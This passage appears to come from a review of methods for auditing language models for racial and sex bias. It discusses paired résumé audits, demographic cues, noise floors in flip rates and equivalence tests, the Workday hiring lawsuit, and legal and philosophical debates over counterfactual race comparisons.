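GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, has no significant gap, and McNemar's test gives only 0.6. But the last column shows that changing the name changed its answer in 7.4% of pairs, more often than for GPT-3.5. Galhotra and colleagues' degree of discrimination counts every changed decision, in either direction, so GPT-5.4-mini looks worse by that measure. The OpenAI models have moved towards neutrality, as Gao and colleagues say, but only on average.

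The changes in both directions could mean that the model favours white names for some jobs and Black names for others. Comparing the gap across occupations or employers would show whether it does. Or the model may be unstable in borderline cases, so that two white names would also get different answers.

GPT-oss-120b is an extreme case. It accepted about 3,100 of the 24,024 candidates with white names, but rejected 1,382 of them, more than 40%, when the identical candidate had a Black name. The reverse happened almost exactly as often. The model also accepted 13% of candidates overall in the race test but 45% in a similar test of gender with the same prompt and advertisements, so something else in the set-up may have changed.

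The gender test compared 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models and found a similar reversal. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by the most (5.80 points), and two showed no significant gap.

### Did the bias reverse?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has changed direction between generations of models, and suggest that training meant to make models behave well caused the change. There is strong evidence that most of the later models they tested lean towards Black and female names, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker because they tested only one older model.

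Claude 2 also dates from 2023, and it favoured Black people when the prompt stated their race. Even GPT-3.5 didn't always favour white people. In Huijzer and Chen's test, it favoured African-Americans over European-Americans when the prompt stated their background, and showed no significant difference when English prompts used names. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also differed in the decisions they tested, the wording and how they signalled race, any of which could affect the result.

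A model's release date also doesn't fully capture how it was trained. Meta released two Llama models four months apart in 2024, and the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.01 points while the larger one showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after the training they suspect, which would be a more direct test.

In the audit, the researchers also limited the models to one-word answers and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. An employer who gives a model a full résumé and lets it reason before answering could get different results.

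### Real applicants and the Workday case

Within these limits, a consistent gap between the groups in a paired audit must come from the names, because the two candidates in each pair differ only in name.

But real applicants differ in more than their names. Like Model 1 in the credit example, a hiring model could ignore an applicant's group and still reject more people from one group, for instance because it marks applicants down for gaps in employment or for attending certain colleges. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same history, so their audit can't detect this kind of disparity.

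It also can't show whether the models choose good employees. The same candidates got a "yes" 13% of the time from one model and 91% from another, and nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well.

Gao and colleagues open their study with a lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) explains in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and received only rejections. He sued in February 2023. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the contested claims on 22 June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside California,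 because Workday allegedly took part in the conduct from its headquarters in the state. She has not found that the software is biased. Workday denies the claims and says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

Even if that is true, it wouldn't settle the case. The judge had earlier rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, and the case is now mainly about disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. A paired audit that changed only his name would leave the college in place. The June ruling also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their employment history.

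To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know what happened to real applicants from each group, and that information is hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protects it.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court in November to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action. Workday argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the applicant data in the case contains no ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

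## Whether an audit measures the group, the cue or the test

The 14-model résumé audit and Huijzer and Chen's test differed on which group GPT-3.5 favours, perhaps because they used different cues for race and tested different decisions. In 2026 several research teams deliberately varied these choices to see how much they affect an audit's result.

### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways of signalling a user's race, three of which also signal sex. They started from requests for advice in which the right answer doesn't depend on either. The user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for in a new job, or whether someone is breaking the law. By recombining 185 sets of symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal scenarios,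 they made 14,440 basic requests. They then added one cue at a time:

- **Name:** a note before the request gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Label:** the note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.
- **Past conversation:** the request follows an earlier exchange between a chatbot and a real person from the group.
- **Dialect:** the request itself is in African American English. This cue signals only race.

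There were 14.8 million prompts across all names, labels and conversations. The study used them to test GPT-5.2 and two small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue, then correlated these shifts across requests. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between the Black and white versions of the same cue, but at only about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. Dialect was the outlier, correlating at about 0.49 with the other cues. So which answers changed depended more on the kind of cue than on the group.

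A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias, though. If a model recommended $2,000 less to every Black user than to the matching white user, the two sets of shifts would correlate perfectly. A tester has to compare the average outcomes to look for bias.

Tonneau and colleagues compared cues in each of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine, at least one cue put Black users ahead of white users while another put them behind, and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. Cues also gave opposite results for men and women in eight combinations. A tester who used a single cue would have got the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of the race comparisons and 22.6% of the sex comparisons.

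These percentages measure disagreement with the majority of cues, and the majority may be wrong. The three lists of names changed the answers in almost identical ways, so counting them separately may have given names too much weight in the majority. Most of the results on race that differed from the majority came from dialect and past conversations, which are arguably closer to how people reveal who they are when they use a chatbot. The dialect comparison also has no white counterpart, since it compares African American English with standard English that carries no cue.

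### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues found two causes. One is that some cues give the model little information about which group the person belongs to. They gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess the user's race. The table shows the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
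| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Name (three lists) | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Past conversation (two sources) | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

If a model treats Black and white names alike, it may be ignoring race, or it may not connect the names with race. Asking the model to guess the race associated with each name is only a rough way to tell which, since a name might affect its answers even if it doesn't report a race when asked.

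The other cause is that cues convey more than group membership. A past conversation adds length and a topic, and dialect changes the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues used a standard formula to rate the difficulty of each text as a US school grade. Past conversations raised the grade by about five, while dialect lowered it by about 0.7. This reading level helped to predict the model's answers in all nine combinations. The race that the model guessed helped to predict them in seven, and in those it was more strongly associated with the answers than the race the cue was supposed to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guessed race was associated with a difference of $1,239 and the intended race with one of $238.

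OLMo 2 shows that the second cause can operate without the first. The model never predicted "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its average outcomes by 4% to 8%, raising them for two kinds of advice and lowering them for the third. It may have been responding to grammar alone. Whether such grammatical features count as part of race is a separate dispute, but someone who uses them gets different advice either way.

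Models can show more bias when a prompt names a person's group than when it only hints at it, although researchers have often found the reverse for race. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, gave ten models descriptions of two writers, one of whom used a regional dialect. The models associated the dialect writer with traits such as being uneducated, and did so more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it showed a passage written in it. A tester therefore can't know in advance which cue will reveal the most bias. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each cue, along with the range, instead of a single average.

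### Rating appeals and ranking them

The form of the question can also affect an audit's result. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, used names to signal race and sex, and gave the appeals to 14 models in three tasks: rating single appeals from 1 to 5, ranking several by priority, and dividing $10,000 among the applicants.

When rating appeals one at a time, the models gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14. Hispanic and Asian applicants also had a small advantage. When ranking appeals side by side, the models placed Asian applicants an average of 0.067 positions behind white ones, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Black applicants had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. Lukk concludes that earlier audits may have disagreed because they used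 different question formats.

Models divided the money differently depending on how obvious the test was. When the appeals were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When Lukk disguised the test by giving each applicant a different story, the typical model split it equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

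Some of that rise may be chance. Lukk averages the absolute size of each model's gap, so a gap in favour of one group can't cancel a gap in favour of another. Once the amounts began to vary, this average would be above zero even if no model preferred any group. The applicants' stories affected the amounts far more than their names did. For instance, applicants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves.

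### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 different names on each of 12 applications per field and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, or ranked four at a time.

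Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find the reversal. They planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Even so, not every gap was close to zero. In 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would come out significant by luck even if names made no difference. To guard against this, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, unless several results are strong. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than white ones, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074. That implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be convincing in a study with one test but isn't enough with 36. In hiring, the advantage was 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk found.

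Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in their ranking tests, which the earlier tests did not. They suggest that forcing models to put equal applicants in order may explain some of Lukk's ranking penalty. When they reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, they found both of Lukk's effects in the same direction, but with intervals wide enough to include zero.

The models usually identified the transparent tests, where only the names differed, as tests for bias. They ranked all four applicants equally in every transparent test, but they also did so when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal rankings for otherwise identical applications therefore don't show that the models treat race with special care.

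### Planted disparities and equivalence tests

A test may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. To check their test, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and measured how much of each the test recovered.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
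| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, so the method works. But the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero, and Lukk's ranking penalty was in that range, so the planted gaps don't show that the test would have detected a penalty of that size.

Equivalence tests give better evidence. The tester starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin, rather than zero as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. To conclude that it is, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie within the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at Lukk's published gaps of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions.

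The hiring ratings passed because the far end of the interval, 0.084 points, was within the margin. The hiring rankings failed at first. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four applications to the original 150. This narrowed the interval, and the rankings passed with its far end at 0.052 positions. Extending a study after seeing the result is usually a weakness, but they disclosed it and had fixed the margin beforehand.

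The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as the one Lukk found could exist in both fields and go undetected in this study.

### First on the list

The largest effect in the study came from list order rather than names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect for any group on the same task was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so being listed first mattered about as much as belonging to any group, but not demonstrably more.

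Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the groups through the positions, so the order of the list couldn't distort their comparisons. The order would matter to an employer who gives a model the candidates alphabetically, since some surname initials are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

The researchers seemed to have found a much larger effect when they reworded the instructions to see whether the wording affected the results. Under one new version, Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than white ones. The cause was how the researchers had assigned the names. Suppose a tester assigns names from four groups in rotation to 12 applications. Because 12 is a multiple of four, each application gets a name from the same group in every round. Something similar had happened here. Under the original wording, the applications that got Black names had an average rating of 2.96,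 and those that got white names averaged 3.39.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell from −0.32 to −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and found an effect of +0.01. The faulty version had compared different applicants instead of the same application under different names. Anyone who tests a model on a subset of cases can make this mistake, and can detect it by checking that every group has the same cases.

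### Asking the same question twice

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the model's answer changes when the tester changes the group. But language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in medical decisions. The researchers gave a model 16 invented patients ten times each and recorded six decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs of an identical prompt gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

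The noise floor is how often a model's decision differs between two runs on the same input. A flip rate is hard to interpret without it, because a model whose decision differs in 10% of identical pairs will also differ in about 10% of pairs that vary only in race, even if race has no effect. Running the same résumés twice would show how much of GPT-5.4-mini's 7.4% flip rate in the résumé audit was noise.

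It's tempting to conclude that a flip rate at or below the noise floor shows that the model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that this is wrong. Let p₀ be the probability that the model prescribes an opioid to a patient described as white, and p₁ the probability for the same patient described as Black. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor for that prompt. One run of each version gives different answers with probability

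p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Because the last term is a square, even a large gap adds very little to the flip rate. Suppose the model prescribes an opioid to the white patient 30% of the time and to the Black patient 20% of the time. The floors are 42% and 32%, with an average of 37%, and the flip rate is 38%. The ten-point gap has raised the flip rate by only one point. If the tester halved the work by measuring the floor only for the white patient, the flip rate would be four points below that floor. The tester might then report that race made no difference, although the Black patient is a third less likely to get the drug.

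The remedy, as in the résumé audit, is to count the changes in each direction separately. Here, only the white patient gets the opioid in 24% of pairs, and only the Black patient does in 14%. With enough pairs, McNemar's test would detect that gap, but it can miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others.

A tester can also try to reduce the noise. With the temperature at 0, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer every time, but a model accessed over the internet still gave different answers in about 2% of pairs. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise from the main model, but the tester is then auditing a five-run vote, which a hospital may not use.

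### An audit of pain treatment

In the United States, doctors have long given Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. Young and Matthews described patients with conditions such as kidney stones or a broken thigh bone, and gave each patient eight identities that combined four races with two sexes, using either a label or a name to indicate the identity. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. Young and Matthews then compared each other identity with a white man who had the same condition.

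Study 1 tested four models on six cases. Study 2 tested 24 configurations of 17 models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the whole study, and Study 1 found no significant differences either.

Study 1 was too small to exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency departments in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and a model could have reproduced that gap without Study 1 detecting it.

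On the same six cases, Study 2 could not have found a significant difference, however badly a model treated Black patients. Its test takes the average difference for each case and calculates how often a result as extreme would occur if each of the six averages had a random sign. The signs can be assigned in only 2⁶ = 64 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The correction for seven identities requires at least one p-value below 0.05/7, or 0.007.

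The other 50 cases are more informative. In 229 of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews showed that the gap in how often a model offered an opioid was smaller than ten percentage points. But nine of the 17 configurations they tested on these cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the decision was rarely close.

The pain ratings gave much tighter limits, with all but one of the 238 differences within a quarter of a point. Here, too, the medical facts largely determined the answers. For each of the six cases in Study 1, Llama 3.2 gave the same rating whoever the patient was. In an early version of the test, the prompts included the patient's own pain rating, and two models repeated it every time. Young and Matthews removed that rating from the prompts because a model that copies a number can't show any bias in it.

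They also compared flip rates with the noise floor. In Study 1, changing the patient's identity changed the strong-opioid decision no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. By Bellibatlu and colleagues' argument, this adds almost nothing. The comparison was also uneven at first, because the two identities shared a random seed (the number that controls a model's random choices) and the reruns did not. When the identities had different seeds too, the flip rates rose to about the noise floor or slightly above it.

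Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. With reasoning on, for instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men ten percentage points more often than to white men.

In Study 1, when the prompts used names, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. This pattern may depend largely on one name. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and for white men these were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Had they used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that Gemma 3 takes the pain of white men less seriously. They present the name's influence as a hypothesis because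 they didn't test the difference between the two names.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. For white men with stated race, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Even two copies of Gemma 3, one on the researchers' computer and one reached through an online service, differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

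### No difference found, and no difference

Finding no difference means that the data are compatible with a gap of zero. To show that any difference is too small to matter, the data must rule out gaps larger than some margin. Either result can occur without the other, and these audits include an example of each combination.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Gap detected? | Gap above the margin ruled out? |
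|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring ratings, Black and white applicants | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 | Yes, before correction | Yes (0.090 points) |
| Hiring rankings, original sample | 0.022 positions | −0.090 to 0.134 | No | No (0.067 positions) |
| Hiring rankings, enlarged sample | 0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 | No | Yes (0.067 positions) |
| DeepSeek's opioid offers, Black and white men | 10.3 percentage points | 4.0 to 17.7 | Yes, within the configuration | No (10 percentage points) |

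Nulls like these can coexist with the small but significant gaps in larger audits. The number of pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap g is roughly

n = 7.84 × d / g²

where d is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 percentage points in the résumé audit, with different answers in 5.8% of pairs, would take about 1,000 pairs to detect. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points would take about 8,000. The résumé audit had 24,024 pairs for each model. Young and Matthews had 150 for each comparison on the clinician's cases, and those pairs came from only 50 patients. They would probably have missed both gaps.

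An audit's result also depends on the margin it uses. A gap of 2.12 points is well inside the ten-point margin that Young and Matthews used for opioids, so the same behavior from GPT-3.5 could count as significantly biased in one study and equivalent to unbiased in another. Ten points may be a reasonable limit for an early check of many models, but it would be a strange one for an employer that screens a million applicants a year, where even a two-point gap would affect 20,000 of every million applicants in the disadvantaged group.

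Lukk's ratings and those of Vohra and Ravikiran may not conflict either. Lukk's interval for the advantage of Black applicants is 0.05 to 0.14 points, and the interval for hiring is 0.002 to 0.092. An advantage of 0.07 points in both settings would fit both results.

Besides sample size, an audit's result can depend on how many of its cases are borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring decisions gave a narrow interval, from 0.5 percentage points against Black applicants to 0.2 points in their favour. That seems to rule out gaps like those in the résumé audit, at least on average across the five models. But each racial group had only 600 decisions, so the estimated gap of 0.2 points comes to about one decision. The names almost never changed an answer, probably because few of the 12 résumés were borderline. The résumé audit used about 6,000 job advertisements, which gave the models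 many more borderline cases. Putting more names on the same 12 résumés would narrow the interval further without showing how the models treat borderline candidates.

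## The argument over whether race can be varied alone

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US federal appeals court said the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. A tester who switches the race in a prompt or on a résumé is asking the same question about a model.

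Holding "everything else" fixed can mean different things. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination because of sex. The majority's test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". They changed the employee's sex and kept his attraction to men, which meant comparing him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenters also changed only his sex, but kept his attraction to people of the same sex. Their comparison was with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that facts about sex alone don't determine which comparison is right.

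Many statisticians count something as a cause only if someone could, in principle, change it for a given person, and nobody can change an applicant's race just before an interview. A tester can get around this by inventing applicants. But Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that asking about the effect of race would be confused even if testers could change people's race.

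### Why "all else equal" may be the wrong comparison

Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view, now common among social scientists, that race is a social category. Slavery, immigration law and segregated schools and housing turned skin colour and ancestry into marks of status. She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist who asked whether people would still step aside if one walker lost the cape and stick, with nothing else changed, would be overlooking a large change, because people would no longer see that walker as a Royal.

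Kohler-Hausmann also argues that identical credentials can mean different things for people of different races. If a tester gives a Black and a white candidate the same high school diploma, an employer may assume, because of segregation, that the Black candidate went to a worse school. Naming a mostly white school for both makes the Black candidate unusual, and many cities have few integrated schools to name instead. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential. The same problem arises with age, as in the example of the 90-year-old junior accountant.

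If the tester removes every difference that comes with race, including what employers assume, only something like skin colour is left. Disliking a skin colour would then be like disliking freckles, and it would be hard to explain why the law forbids one and not the other. But if the tester leaves those differences in, the test no longer holds everything else equal.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is partly a moral judgement. She uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a thick ethical concept, which both describes and judges, as "coward" does. Measuring the effect of race provides only the description. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if treated as white and 95% if treated as African American. People can accept those figures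 and still disagree about whether Harvard wronged anyone, as they did before the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2023.

She thinks paired audits are convincing because most people already agree that candidates with these credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. There is no such agreement, she argues, when a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts. If the employer rejects only the man, whether that is sex discrimination depends on what clothing an employer may fairly expect.

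The argument matters in court. Kohler-Hausmann describes 18 federal cases in New York in which people were charged with planning to rob drug stash houses that undercover operations had invented. None of the 95 defendants was white. A judge still refused to order the government to hand over evidence about how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants couldn't identify a white person the agents had left alone after that person told an informant about robbing drug dealers. Kohler-Hausmann wrote an expert report in that litigation, so she is not a neutral observer, but the difficulty extends beyond these cases because the more segregated a society is, the harder it is to find two people who differ only in race.

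Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) make a related complaint in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, that fairness researchers usually treat race in data sets as a fixed property of a person, although someone had to assign it. One of ProPublica's journalists told them that he didn't know how the county had classified the defendants in the COMPAS data by race. They also cite a sociologist who observed that a person's race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. So a tester who switches the race column in such data is switching a label whose origin nobody has documented.

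### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that testers study perceived race. The tester changes what an employer believes about the applicant's race, for instance through a name, and compares the employer's decisions. The applicant and everything that happened to them before that moment stay the same.

This gives the change a definite time, so a tester can say which facts came before it and hold those constant. It also holds employers responsible only for their own decisions. An employer who receives two equal résumés and prefers the white name has done something wrong, whoever is to blame for unequal schools. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that limiting responsibility in this way depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

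Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that people perceive more than skin colour or ancestry when they perceive race. If they didn't, a tester could add race to a file and leave the rest of the file alone. The paper cites experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it, and another in which people more often classified someone as Black when that person wore low-status clothes. Perceptions of race and of other facts therefore shape each other.

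The usual formula for the effect of perceived race on, say, a prosecutor's decision is

average of [Y(Black, x) − Y(white, x)]

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and x is the rest of the file. The formula treats x as the same in both terms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that a prosecutor never reads "no prior arrests" about a person of no race. If the prosecutor believes that police arrest Black people more often, a clean record is more surprising for a Black defendant. Likewise, telling the prosecutor that both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, makes the location expected for one defendant and unexpected for the other. Making the files equal in one respect makes them unequal in another.

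This matters most when a study finds no difference. Gaebler and colleagues reported in 2022 that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people with similar files at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people. Two prior arrests would then suggest about ten offences by a Black defendant and twenty by a white one. A prosecutor who charged both at the same rate would treat equal records alike but be harsher on the Black defendant relative to past conduct. By the same reasoning, a higher charging rate for white people with the same records would not prove discrimination against them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the tester must first decide which facts prosecutors ought to treat as equal, and defend that choice openly.

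Their reply is less damaging when an audit does find a gap. If an employer rejects Jamal because of an assumption about his school but invites Greg, who has the same diploma, the name still changed the decision. It did so through an assumption that many people would call a stereotype. The audit can't distinguish that stereotype from a dislike of Black people, but it can show unequal treatment without doing so.

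### Race as a bundle, and names as signals

Another proposal, made by Sen and Wasow in 2016, is to treat race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but a tester can change one stick at a time and report its effect. This fits the evidence that different cues for the same group can move a language model's answers in opposite directions. It also discourages testers from presenting the effect of a name as the effect of race in general.

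Kohler-Hausmann answers that changing one stick may change the effects of the others, because each gets part of its meaning from the rest. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects instead that calling a name part of race doesn't explain why testers choose names so carefully. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted names that signaled race, so in their 2004 résumé experiment they dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black Americans but which people in a survey didn't associate with Black people.

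Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal of race. The tester changes the name from what it would be if the applicant were Black to what it would be if the applicant were white, and records any change in the decision. The applicant's race stays the same, but the result shows how race affects decisions through that signal. Similarly, an art dealer can't change whether a painting is a forgery, but can describe an original as a forgery and see how far the offers fall.

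The signal view also answers the example of the Royals. Giving an ordinary islander a cape and stick wouldn't explain why the island has Royals or whether it should. But if people then step off the pavement for the impostor, that is good evidence of how they treat Royals. Weinberger adds that a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish rejecting a candidate because of race from simply disliking the candidate. That would be impossible if no one could tell a change of race from a change of everything.

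Testers don't always have to alter a signal of race themselves. A 2006 study by Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops during the day with those at night, when police can't easily see a driver's race. A larger racial disparity during the day would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

The method works less well when many signals act together. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. Even so, voters may have held Clinton's sex against her, because people may judge a smiling man differently from a smiling woman. A fair test would have to change the smiles too, and then perhaps the voice and posture. Weinberger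 accepts that at some point the list of things to change becomes open-ended and the causal question loses its meaning.

A text-only audit is much closer to the favourable end of that range because the tester controls every word. But a résumé can contain other signals, such as the college listed on Derek Mobley's.

Mossé and colleagues doubt that the signal view fully answers the original objection. To keep race separate from its signals, a tester has to say that names, schools and social position only indicate race and are not part of it. That leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Kohler-Hausmann rejects.

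### Causes at two levels of detail

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both claims, that social facts help to make up race and that race can cause a decision. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, the red and the crimson both cause the peck. No one can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, but red is still a cause. This only means that the two colors belong in separate descriptions of the same event, red in a coarse one and crimson in a finer one.

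They treat race as a coarse description of a person. The fine description lists the person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position, and a rule called an alignment assigns each combination of these details to a race. Changing a person's race then means changing the fine details enough to move the person into another category, so the tester no longer has to treat race as independent of them.

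For this to work, it must not matter much which details the tester changes. Mossé and colleagues call this condition causal consistency, and they accept an approximate version. It holds for the bird, which stops pecking after any shift from a shade of red to a shade of blue. It could easily fail for race, because changing "Greg" to "Jamal" may affect an employer differently from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. The conflicting results from different cues suggest that it often does fail for language models, at least when testers use one cue at a time.

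Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves the moral question open. Someone who believes dress is part of gender can still put a man and a woman in skirts, if the aim is to compare how employers treat men who break the dress code with how they treat women who follow it. A résumé audit involves a similar choice. Few real Black applicants may have the same record as the white applicant, so the audit may compare a typical member of one group with an unusual member of the other. That is reasonable if the tester thinks those two people deserve equal treatment, but it may reveal little about how employers treat most Black applicants.

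They add that "because of race" can mean two things. A tester may ask how an employer would have treated this applicant if the applicant had been white, or how the applicant would have fared in a society where race had a different meaning. Both are causal questions, but editing a résumé can only help answer the first.

### Changing race together with its effects

In a paired audit, the tester changes the applicant's race or sex and leaves the rest of the record alone. A tester who thinks race or sex shaped other parts of the record can change those too. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* with an invented loan applicant, a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. The bank's model uses only salary and balance, and it rejects her.

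The method starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects:

sex → salary and balance → decision

There is no arrow straight from sex to the decision, because the model doesn't receive the applicant's sex. The graph comes with equations that say how sex affects salary and balance, and each equation has a term, u, for everything else about the person that matters. The tester then takes three steps:

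1. Use the woman's actual record to work out her values of u.
2. Set sex to male.
3. Put her values of u back into the equations and calculate a new salary and balance.

This gives a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. In the simplest kind of model, being a woman lowers each figure by a set amount, and the calculation adds that amount back. Fixing sex at "male" in an ordinary generator would also tend to produce higher salaries, but those men would not be based on this particular woman.

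Kusner and colleagues had already used such counterparts to define counterfactual fairness. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | x, a)

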